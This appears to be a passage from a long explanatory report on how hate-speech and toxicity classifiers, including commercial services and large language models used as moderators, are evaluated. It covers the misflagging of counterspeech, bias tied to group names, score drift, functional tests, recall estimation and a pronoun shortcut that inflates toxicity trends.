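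In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this on pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful statement and a reply that experts had written to counter it. The two usually shared a phrase of three or four words. The table gives results for three Perspective attributes and for GPT-4, the newest model in the study, which is now several generations old.

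| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

No classifier did well on both kinds of text, although the samples were small, with margins of error of up to ten percentage points. Gligorić and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, and GPT-4 mistook 20 percent of the counterspeech for use. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it later flagged as harmful 15.8 percent of the replies it had misjudged on this question, compared with 4.5 percent of those it had judged correctly.

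GPT-4 also made more mistakes about some groups than others, flagging 12 percent of the replies that defended Jews but only 1 percent of those that defended women. It seemed to make more mistakes when replies contained quotation marks, even though these ought to help. Among replies to hate speech, it flagged 29 percent of those with quotation marks and 7 percent of the rest. This is weak evidence, because the percentages suggest that only seven of these replies had quotation marks. The same pattern appeared for misinformation, with somewhat more cases.

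The researchers then changed GPT-4's instructions. They explained the distinction, added that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples, and had the model reason step by step before answering. The share of counterspeech it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, but the share of hateful statements it caught also fell, from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. Examples alone, or the explanation alone, reduced the share of counterspeech wrongly flagged to about 5 percent.

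The new instructions reduce the total number of mistakes if a site has at least one counterspeech reply for every three hateful comments. Per 100 comments of each kind, they prevent about seven replies from being wrongly flagged but let through about two more hateful comments. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could also help people evade moderation by presenting their own hatred as a quotation.

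### Hate without the usual words

A classifier that relies on certain words will also miss hateful comments that lack them. A site that used Perspective's insult score to look for hate speech would have missed 61 percent of the hateful statements in the table above.

A classifier can miss attacks on one group while catching similar ones on another. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT on a dataset that records whom each hateful text attacks. Accuracy was 78 percent overall but varied greatly by target. The word overlap in the table is the share of the most frequent words in texts about a group that are also frequent in the rest of the data.

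| Target | Training examples | Word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 65% | 73% |
| Black people | 1,580 | 79% | 81% |
| South Asians | 274 | 51% | 86% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% | 43% |
| East Asians | 144 | 47% | 74% |
| Black women | 144 | 45% | 41% |

The dataset had more than 3,000 examples of attacks on women or on Black people, but these did not help BERT much with attacks on Black women. If BERT had learned a general idea of what an attack on a group is, it should have done much better. Shah and colleagues think the low scores come from few examples and from people using different words against different groups. Both probably contribute, but neither explains why accuracy was 74 percent for East Asians, a group with exactly as many examples as Black women and nearly the same word overlap.

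### When is a word fair evidence?

The link between a group's name and hate speech, which we have so far treated as an artefact, is partly real. Hate speech has to attack a protected group, so a comment that names one is more likely to be hateful than a comment that doesn't. In the earlier example of a keyword search, 3 percent of the platform's comments with a religious group's name were hateful, about ten times the average. A classifier that gave the name no weight would lose information. The artefact is the difference between that 3 percent and the 75 or 99 percent of such comments that are hateful in a badly built training set.

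*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks requiring real understanding of language, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, because a competent reader would judge a word by its context and the word alone should give no information about the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects that this treats all such correlations alike, although only some have a direct causal explanation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on but that don't determine it by themselves, and considers the second kind more common in language tasks.

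For moderation, the second view is more useful, because a site can apply it to its own policy. If changing a word would change the correct decision, the word is evidence. "People of that religion have no business living in this town" would no longer be hate speech if it were about drivers of a certain car, so "religion" is evidence. But a sexist remark about a football commentator would still be sexist if she were a chef, so "football" is an artefact. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test based on such changes. Invariance tests change something that should not affect the label, and sensitivity tests make the smallest change that should reverse it.

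Whether a word is good evidence or an artefact depends on the category being detected as well as the word. Removing a swear word can change whether a comment is profane, but it rarely changes whether the comment attacks a religion. Swearing is therefore good evidence for a classifier of offensive language but an artefact for a classifier of hate speech. If a site changes its policy, good evidence may become an artefact, or the reverse, even though the model stays the same.

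An experiment in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) suggests how much real information group names carry. The researchers trained BERT on posts from Gab and ran it on 12,500 New York Times articles that mentioned various groups. It flagged about 22 percent of the articles as hate speech, although they should have contained none outside quotations. Deleting 25 group words from all the texts reduced this to about 10 percent, but it also lowered recall on Gab posts from 66.8 to 60.1 percent and slightly lowered precision. Recall varied by about seven points between training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A simpler model that only counted words also lost precision and recall when the words were deleted.

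Kennedy and colleagues also listed the 20 words that raised BERT's hate score most. Many were slurs, which are strong evidence of hate in most contexts. Others, such as "muslim" and "mexican", are weak evidence of hate, and the model gave them too much weight. The list also included "nitrous" and "niro", probably because BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces and these two begin like a racial slur.

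Treating a group's name as evidence that a comment is harmful can be unfair even when the evidence is accurate. People who belong to a group mention it more often than others do, so any weight the classifier gives the name raises the scores of their harmless comments because of what other people write. How much this harms them depends on how the site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes comments above a threshold, a bias against the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word would appear sooner than others.

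## How can anyone check what a classifier measures?

A classifier that reacts to the word "gay" and one that detects attacks on gay people will give most comments the same label, so a site can't tell from a good score on held-out data which one it has. Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires, because they can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly and compare it with the answers. They use the term construct validity for how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a particular construct.

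In their review of research with Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers should develop a measurement. Researchers start with a concept, a broad and disputed notion such as online abuse, and narrow it to a construct by defining explicitly what counts. They then build an instrument that turns the construct into numbers. For a comment classifier, the instrument includes the labelling instructions, the training comments, the model and the threshold. The evidence has to cover every step, because a model can reproduce its annotators' labels perfectly even if the annotators had the wrong instructions.

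The evidence also has to match how the score will be used. A score may be good enough to move rude comments up a queue but useless for comparing how much hate different groups receive. Wang and Song (2026) stress in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that such comparisons require measurement invariance, which means that the classifier measures the same construct for every group. If a classifier misses more of the attacks on one group than on others, its counts will make that group look safer than it is.

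### Perspective's definition and its score

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the labelling instructions let annotators call a comment toxic for either reason alone. The comment about bus fares in the first section calls some passengers idiots, but few readers would leave over it. Annotators could label it toxic even though it doesn't meet the public definition, so Perspective learned a wider category than the one Jigsaw describes to its users.

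The second part of the definition is itself doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and a study that found toxic Twitter conversations grow larger and deeper. Some readers may still leave while others stay to argue. If so, the effect depends on the reader as well as the comment, and a program given only the comment can't predict it.

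Jigsaw's documentation also explains the score in two ways that are hard to reconcile. One is that 0.9 means nine in ten readers would find the comment toxic. The other is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose the normalisation worked perfectly, so that nine in ten comments with a score of 0.9 in that dataset are toxic. On a site where toxic comments make up a share b of the total, the odds that a comment with score s is toxic are

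odds = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b)

In the Civil Comments threads, where 7.6 percent of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with a score of 0.9 is toxic would be 9 × 0.082, or about 0.74 to 1. Only 43 percent of the comments with that score would be toxic. On a site where 1 percent of comments are toxic, the share would be 8 percent.

Perspective also processes only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that its published documentation omits. An insult after the 501st character has no effect on the score.

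Jigsaw's retraining could also change what a score of 0.9 meant, and the company did not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give language models the first part of each sentence, called the prompt, to see whether the models continue it with something toxic. The collection's makers had scored everything with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same prompts again in February 2023, the number that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49 percent drop, although these counts give 46 percent. Scores for threats changed more than those for any other attribute.

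The newer version may well have been better, since a drop could come from fewer false alarms. But old and new scores were no longer comparable. Rescoring the same outputs changed 24 places on HELM, a public ranking of 37 language models. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd, although the share of outputs counted as toxic changed by less than two percentage points on average. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it regularly. A news site could do this with a few hundred old comments and review its threshold whenever their scores changed.

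Hartmann and colleagues found that some papers used the toxicity score to study hate speech and others used it to study political incivility. One study they cite compared Perspective with people's judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and found an F1 of 0.33 at the best possible threshold.

Agreement with a test set can be misleading even when the construct is right. Most toxicity test sets use labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a model can score well by following that scheme, whether or not the scheme captures toxicity. Some researchers used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the models trained on it, so models got credit for copying Perspective's mistakes.

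This criticism comes from a position paper that argues for publicly governed tools. The paper acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Perspective's closed competitors may be no better. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers its current model under a name that always refers to the latest version, so that model can also change without the user noticing.

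### Short sentences with known answers

A functional test checks one ability at a time, using inputs with a clear right answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created the best-known set for hate speech, *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants". The other eleven contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each case, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.

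Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on four classifiers. Two were BERT models, one trained on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. The other two were commercial services, Perspective's identity attack score and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases that three of these classifiers got right on four pairs of related tests.

| Test | Right answer | BERT (Davidson) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
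|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a group scum or a pest | Hateful | 91 | 99 | 10 |
| Quoting such a remark to condemn it | Harmless | 27 | 16 | 80 |
| "[Group] lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85 | 96 | 3 |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 13 | 4 | 96 |
| Attacking a group with swearing | Hateful | 83 | 100 | 1 |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | Harmless | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Using a slur as an insult | Hateful | 60 | 66 | 50 |
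| Using a slur about oneself or friends | Harmless | 40 | 28 | 19 |

The two results of a pair are informative only when read together. SiftNinja got 96 percent of the "No [group] deserves to die" cases right because it flagged hardly anything. Perspective flagged nearly all the sentences that deny a group's lives matter, but it also flagged nearly all the sentences that defend a group, so it evidently wasn't responding to the negation. On swearing, however, BERT and Perspective both did well on each half of the pair, so they had learned more than a list of rude words.

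The overall score doesn't show any of this. Because 68.8 percent of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged every case would be right 68.8 percent of the time. That is better than either BERT model, at 63.2 and 60.2 percent, and not far below Perspective, at 76.6 percent.

The tests can reveal specific weaknesses in a classifier, but passing one shows only that the weakness did not appear in these sentences. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power". The sentences average fewer than nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Many tests with 140 cases consist of 20 sentences, each repeated for seven groups, so they contain less variety than 140 separately written sentences would. The researchers also left out humour and other material whose label people dispute, so a good result does not show how a classifier handles borderline comments. They suggest training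 on similar sentences to repair weaknesses, but this makes it harder to tell from the test whether the model has learned to handle negation or just these phrasings.

Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current language models in September 2026, and each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95 percent. But this overall figure does not show that two of the models missed attacks on women more often than the same sentences about other groups. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three smaller, older open models misjudged between 77 and 94 percent of the cases that quote hate to condemn it.

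Sometimes a model fails a test case because of how the test defines harm. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 cases wrong, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Of these, 24 were abusive sentences, such as "You are human garbage," that did not attack a protected group. HateCheck labels them harmless because they aren't hate speech. A site that also wants to remove personal abuse might prefer the models' answers.

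Functional tests don't translate easily. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, includes a test for hateful slurs, on which twelve language models score anywhere from 0 to 100 percent in one result table. Every score there is a multiple of one eighth, so the test probably has only eight cases.

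### Testing on another dataset

Researchers can also train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. If it learned that "football" signals sexism, as classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did, that association won't help it with tweets that someone else collected. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed such studies and concluded that the field had greatly overestimated how well its models performed. Two once-leading methods lost around 30 points of F1 on a new dataset. BERT, trained and tested on various pairs of four datasets, lost between 2 and 30 points.

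A difference in base rates can cause part of such a drop. A classifier with 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate has an F1 for hateful comments of 86 percent if half the comments are hateful, but 71 percent if a tenth are. However, several of the studies used macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and for harmless comments, which in this example falls only from 87 to 84 percent. Base rates alone are therefore unlikely to explain a loss of 30 points.

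Differences in definition are harder to rule out. Yin and Zubiaga cite a study that compared the typical vocabulary of each category across datasets and found that hate speech in the Davidson data differed greatly from hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's. A classifier that had learned one definition perfectly would still do badly on labels based on the other. The meaning of broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" varies less between teams, which may also be why models carry over better for those labels than for hate speech.

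A classifier can also do well on a second dataset for the wrong reason. If the builders of both datasets found their hateful examples by searching for slurs, a classifier that detects only slurs will do well on both. In one study in the review, classifiers trained on any of three datasets scored above 70 on the other two, but around 60 or less when the training or test data came from outside those three. A site choosing a classifier would learn most by testing it on datasets whose builders found comments in different ways but used nearly the same definition of hate.

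### Auditing commercial services

Most commercial services don't reveal their training data or let customers retrain the model, so outsiders can only send in texts and study the scores. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, between March and August 2024.

Their first experiment used four existing datasets, and about half the texts in each were hateful. For each service, the table shows the percentage of harmless texts it flagged, which the researchers call over-moderation, and the percentage of hateful texts it missed, which they call under-moderation.

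| Dataset | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer news comments) | 8 / 8 | 58 / 2 | 20 / 28 | 17 / 26 | 3 / 21 |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 44 / 20 | 77 / 4 | 61 / 10 | 41 / 9 | 42 / 21 |
| SBIC (real posts, often implicit) | 13 / 25 | 50 / 22 | 32 / 42 | 9 / 53 | 22 / 55 |
| ToxiGen (mostly machine-written, implicit) | 7 / 52 | 39 / 36 | 16 / 64 | 6 / 33 | 1 / 75 |

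One of these figures is probably wrong. OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3 percent, which would mean it missed about 54 percent of the hateful texts, not 33 percent.

No service did well on all four datasets. Perspective looks excellent on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw published that dataset, so the model may have trained on some of it. Google's service caught nearly all the explicit hate because it flagged so much. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

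A high miss rate can come from the threshold rather than from what the model has learned. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, yet its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, which means it usually gave hateful texts higher scores than harmless ones. Most of the hateful texts still scored too low to be flagged, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

The datasets also differ in topic, length and wording, so comparing error rates between groups can't show whether a group's name caused the errors. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore changed only the name. They replaced a word for a minority with its majority counterpart in tens of thousands of sentences and compared the scores. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24. Words for Latino people often lowered it slightly, perhaps because the training data contained few attacks on them. Google's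 false positive rates had led the researchers to expect a lot of bias against Muslims, but the swaps revealed little. They suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives, which swapping only the group's name would not reveal.

Developers could run this kind of swap test themselves with little effort, but most studies do not fully report any analysis of bias. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which only 35.7 percent fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to do so.

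In the third experiment, the researchers hid different combinations of words from the services to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Two of them then read about 2,000 of the errors and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27 percent of Microsoft's false positives but 6 percent of Perspective's. Implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28 percent of the misses, depending on the service.

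Reading the errors also revealed labeling mistakes in the datasets. The two researchers judged 13 percent of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 11 percent. An audit that only compared Perspective's output with the labels would have counted all of these as Perspective's errors. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes of the errors, with a kappa of about 0.6.

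### Estimating how much a classifier misses

All these tests use sentences from other sources. A site that wants to know how a classifier performs on its own comments needs a representative sample of them, like the random tweets in the Twitter audit. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since the site can label a few hundred flagged comments. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the harmful comments the classifier misses are few among a huge number of harmless ones.

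Suppose a site receives a million comments and its classifier flags 10,000. Moderators label a random sample of the flagged comments and find that 20 percent are hateful, so about 2,000 flags are correct. They also label 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged comments and find 2 hateful ones, or 0.1 percent. That suggests 990 missed comments, and

recall = 2,000 / (2,000 + 990) = 67 percent

This estimate depends on just two comments. If the moderators had found one, the estimated recall would be 80 percent, and with three it would be 57 percent. For 2 found in 2,000, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.012 to 0.36 percent, which means between 120 and 3,580 missed comments. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 36 to 94 percent.

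The flagged comments add much less uncertainty. If the site labelled 500 of them, the share of correct flags would probably lie between 16.5 and 23.5 percent. That range alone would vary recall between about 62 and 70 percent.

Labelling errors can distort the estimate more than chance does. A moderator who wrongly labels 1 percent of harmless comments as hateful would add about 20 mistaken labels to the 2 correct ones in the sample of unflagged comments. The site would then estimate that its classifier had missed nearly 11,000 hateful comments and that its recall was about 16 percent. As in the Twitter audit, a second person should check every hateful label in this sample.

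Labelling more random comments narrows the interval, but slowly. With 20,000 labelled comments, 20 of them hateful, it would run from 57 to 77 percent. At the 52 cents a tweet that Rahman and colleagues paid, those labels would cost over $10,000.

The site can use its labels more efficiently by sampling according to score. Even a poor classifier tends to rank hateful comments above most others, so many of the missed ones will lie just below the threshold. Suppose 900 of the 990 missed hateful comments are among the 45,000 unflagged comments with the highest scores. The site labels 1,000 comments from this group and 1,000 from the remaining 945,000. It then multiplies the share of hateful comments in each sample by the size of its group and adds the results to estimate the total missed. Without this weighting, the high-scoring comments would count for far too much.

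In the first group, the moderators would find about 20 hateful comments instead of fewer than two. The typical error in the estimated number of missed comments would fall from about 700 to about 350. Halving the error would otherwise take four times as many labels. If the low-scoring group contained no hateful comments, the interval for recall would run from about 59 to 78 percent.

But the site can't assume that, and it can't prove it by labeling 1,000 comments from the low-scoring group. It would most likely find no hateful comments among them, but that result would still be compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, or about 2,800 more missed comments. Recall could then be as low as 35 percent. The example also favors the classifier, because it places 97 percent of all hateful comments in the top 5.5 percent of scores. In the Twitter audit, about half of the hateful tweets were outside the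 top 3.2 percent.

A site that repeats the check every month can combine its low-scoring samples. If a year's 12,000 labels include no hateful comments, the site could plausibly be missing at most about 240 there per million comments. This works only if the classifier and the kinds of comments people post stay much the same. If the provider retrains the model halfway through the year, the groups no longer contain the same kinds of comments, and the site has to start counting again.

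## Do large language models avoid these errors?

A large language model can take a site's written policy as input, whereas a supervised classifier has to infer the rules from labelled comments. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces two moderation models that anyone can download, recommends this approach for new kinds of harm, policies that have to change quickly, and developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier.

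Violent threats, with only a few hundred training examples, fit that description well. A site can define a threat in a paragraph, edit the paragraph if it changes its policy on joking threats, and add the article and earlier comments as context.

### From a written policy to a decision

A model given the policy and a comment can answer in several forms. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, answers "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, counted a score above 0.5 as a violation. A site can also ask a model for a rating from 0 to 100. The site can adjust the threshold for a probability or a rating, but not for plain yes-or-no answers like those GPT-5.1 gave on random tweets.

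Some guard models accept any policy, while others have one built in. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares several open models. It supplies its own policy to gpt-oss-safeguard and to Shieldstral, a small model from Mistral AI, but not to Qwen3Guard, which has built-in rules.

Human labels still play a part in training. OpenAI trained an internal tool by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, and it built gpt-oss-safeguard on the same approach. The experts' examples came from OpenAI's policies, so a newspaper that writes its own rule has to trust that the model's skill carries over to that rule.

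OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the results of three tests. In the hardest, the larger model had to apply several policies to each text, and an answer counted only if it was right under all of them. It did so for 46.3 percent of the texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the model it was adapted from. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than this combined score. With five policies and independent errors, 86 percent accuracy on each would produce about the same figure. On two public datasets, one of them made up of messages to a chatbot, the larger model's F1 scores were 83 and 79 percent.

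OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning model, and that the model is too slow and costly to run on everything. For some subjects, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select material for the reasoning model to review. A site that copies this arrangement will still miss the harmful comments that the small classifier misses, because the reasoning model never receives them.

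Newer "decision models" are designed to be faster by choosing among fixed answers instead of writing text. PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, applies a policy written in plain English in under 50 milliseconds, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*).

### Results on ordinary posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used posts from the social network Bluesky to test language models that also process images. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 random posts under Bluesky's rules, which cover pornography, self-harm and rudeness as well as threats and intolerance, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 2.7 percent of the posts broke the rules. The table compares the models, given the full written policy in the prompt, with Bluesky's own mix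 of software and human moderators on the same posts.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Shieldstral (open guard model) | 7% | 96% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

The recall figures are based on fewer than thirty posts, so Gemini's true recall could be from just under 50 to about 80 percent. Even so, the best general-purpose models found far more of these posts than Bluesky did, without being trained on Bluesky's decisions. Shieldstral, a model built for applying policies, flagged a third of the random posts.

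The number of posts the models flagged depended heavily on the wording of the policy. Given only a short description of each category, they flagged many more posts than the human labellers did. Detailed rules, including what each category excludes, roughly halved the number of flags. Written exceptions seem to serve some of the same purpose as the harmless examples used to train a classifier.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the rules with ten past decisions per category. Gemini did about as well as before. Gemma's recall rose to 92 percent, but its precision fell to 31 percent. It also ran about six times more slowly because it had to process all the examples with every post.

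### Does the model follow the rule?

Better results with a longer policy don't prove that a model applies the policy, since the extra text might only make it more cautious. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and a decision model called Jev. Supplying the definition changed up to 28 percent of a model's answers. It significantly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 29 percent of the comparisons and worsened it in another 29 percent.

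The labels may account for some of these errors. Annotators who get a short definition tend to label much as they would without one, so a model that applies the definition faithfully will often disagree with them. The results fit this explanation. On HateCheck, where each case was written to fit the test's own definition, GPT-6 Sol had a macro-averaged F1 of 98 percent. On comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it had 68 percent, well below the 80 percent of a much smaller decision model.

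A more direct test is to change the rule and see whether the decisions change. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, had two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, decide on 500 tweets without any policy. They then gave the models either a stricter or a more permissive policy. The models reversed between 48 and 73 percent of the decisions that conflicted with it.

These figures overstate how often the models failed to follow a new policy. For the stricter policy, Barreto and colleagues counted a conflict for every tweet that a model had first allowed. For Llama, most of those tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, so the stricter policy allowed them too and the model's first answer was still correct. The experiment shows that small models follow a new policy only partly, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to follow it.

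Reading context is harder for language models than following a rule. Chance and Chang took 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some members of the insulted groups also use among themselves. At least five people from the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. Chance and Chang compared those judgements with the answers of eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o, LlamaGuard 3 and ShieldGemma, all from an earlier generation than the models in the table above. Agreement, measured by kappa, never exceeded 0.30 and sometimes fell below zero. The systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

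Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma improved most, but largely because it became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would also miss more real abuse.

### The word "you"

None of these tests would reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to look for. Yue found one by comparing model labels with human labels on 1,251,487 news comments from Civil Comments, arranged in their original reply threads. Crowd workers had rated each comment without seeing the one it answered, and Yue counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters rated it toxic.

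The study tested seven language models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the crowd, with four options from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The other five were open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B, OLMo-2 7B, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For these, Yue used the probability of a toxic answer as a score and set the threshold so that each model flagged as many comments as the crowd did.

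Haiku flagged 22 percent of all comments, about three times as many as the crowd did, and the crowd agreed with little more than a fifth of those flags. The wrong flags were concentrated in comments that address someone. The table shows the percentage of non-toxic comments that each labeller flagged, grouped by how often the comments used "you", "your" or a related word. Detoxify is a small open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and its threshold was set so that it flagged as many comments as the crowd did.

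| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Longer comments are more likely to contain "you", but the pattern held among comments of similar length. It also held among comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, not even a mild insult, where Haiku's rate rose from 8.3 to 42.9 percent.

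Yue tested whether the word "you" itself causes the flags by using a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their". The models then labelled the original and edited comments in one shuffled batch. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among clearly harmless replies at least two levels down in a thread, the edit cut the share Haiku flagged from 28.4 to 19.5 percent and the share Sonnet flagged from 33.6 to 21.9 percent.

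Such edits can produce odd sentences, so Sonnet also wrote two natural paraphrases of each comment, one keeping "you" and one in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7 percent of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1 percent of those in the third person. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8 to 14.6 percent.

Human raters also respond to "you", but far less than Haiku does. Some of Haiku's response may be justified, because "you" can make a comment ruder. "You're lecturing a fence post" is a small insult to the reader, while "They're lecturing a fence post" insults nobody present. The edit also lowered Haiku's flags on comments that the crowd called toxic, from 74 to 65 percent, so it may remove some real evidence of toxicity. How much is unknown, because nobody asked people to rate the edited versions.

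Smaller classifiers share the weakness to some degree. When the language models flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, they still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none, compared with 3.2 times for Detoxify. Haiku and Sonnet cause more trouble at their own settings because they flag so many comments overall. A site that let Haiku hold comments would hold about half of the harmless ones in which one reader addresses another at length.

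### A false rise in toxicity

The same error can mislead anyone who uses a model to study conversations. People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they use words like "you" more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23 percent of those that open a thread contain such a word, compared with 61 percent of those six or more replies down. A model that treats these words as signs of toxicity will therefore wrongly label more comments as toxic deeper in a thread.

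With each level of replies, the share of comments labeled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Haiku's increase reaches 4.7 points by the fifth level, in a collection where only 7.6 percent of comments are toxic. A researcher using Haiku's labels would conclude that arguments escalate, and a site might start closing long threads. The difference between the two trends disappears when only comments with the same number of "you"s are compared. Rewriting the pronouns in a sample of about 60,000 comments removed two thirds of the difference.

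Showing Haiku the comment being answered, to make clear that "you" was only part of a reply, made the error worse. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Other raters had relabelled some of the comments with the earlier one in view, and their labels showed no rise, so the context had not revealed toxicity that the first raters missed. With the earlier comment shown, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the gap, so Haiku was also reacting to something else in these exchanges.

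Better instructions and longer reasoning did not help either. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the gap by 0.26 points per level, and letting it reason at length before answering increased it by 0.83.

### Why a good kappa doesn't rule this out

Researchers who adopt a model usually check it against a few hundred human labels and report kappa. Yue proves that this says very little about a trend. The slope of toxicity against depth is a weighted sum of the labels,

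slope = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is positive for comments deeper than average and negative for shallower ones. Kappa depends only on how many comments the labeller gets right and wrong in each category. Moving a wrong flag from a shallow harmless comment to a deep one leaves kappa unchanged but makes the slope steeper.

Even with a kappa of 0.9, which few human annotators reach, a labeller that flags as many news comments as the crowd could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12. The slope is highest when all the flags, correct and incorrect, are on the deepest comments available, and lowest when they are on the shallowest.

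These are worst cases, and real errors rarely fall into such damaging patterns. In six of the seven collections Yue examined, labellers with a higher kappa tended to distort the trend less. But even a small increase in false positives with depth can create a false trend. Suppose 10 percent of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A labeller finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless comments at depth 0, rising by one percentage point per level. Its kappa is 0.58, better than many trained annotators achieve, yet its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant.

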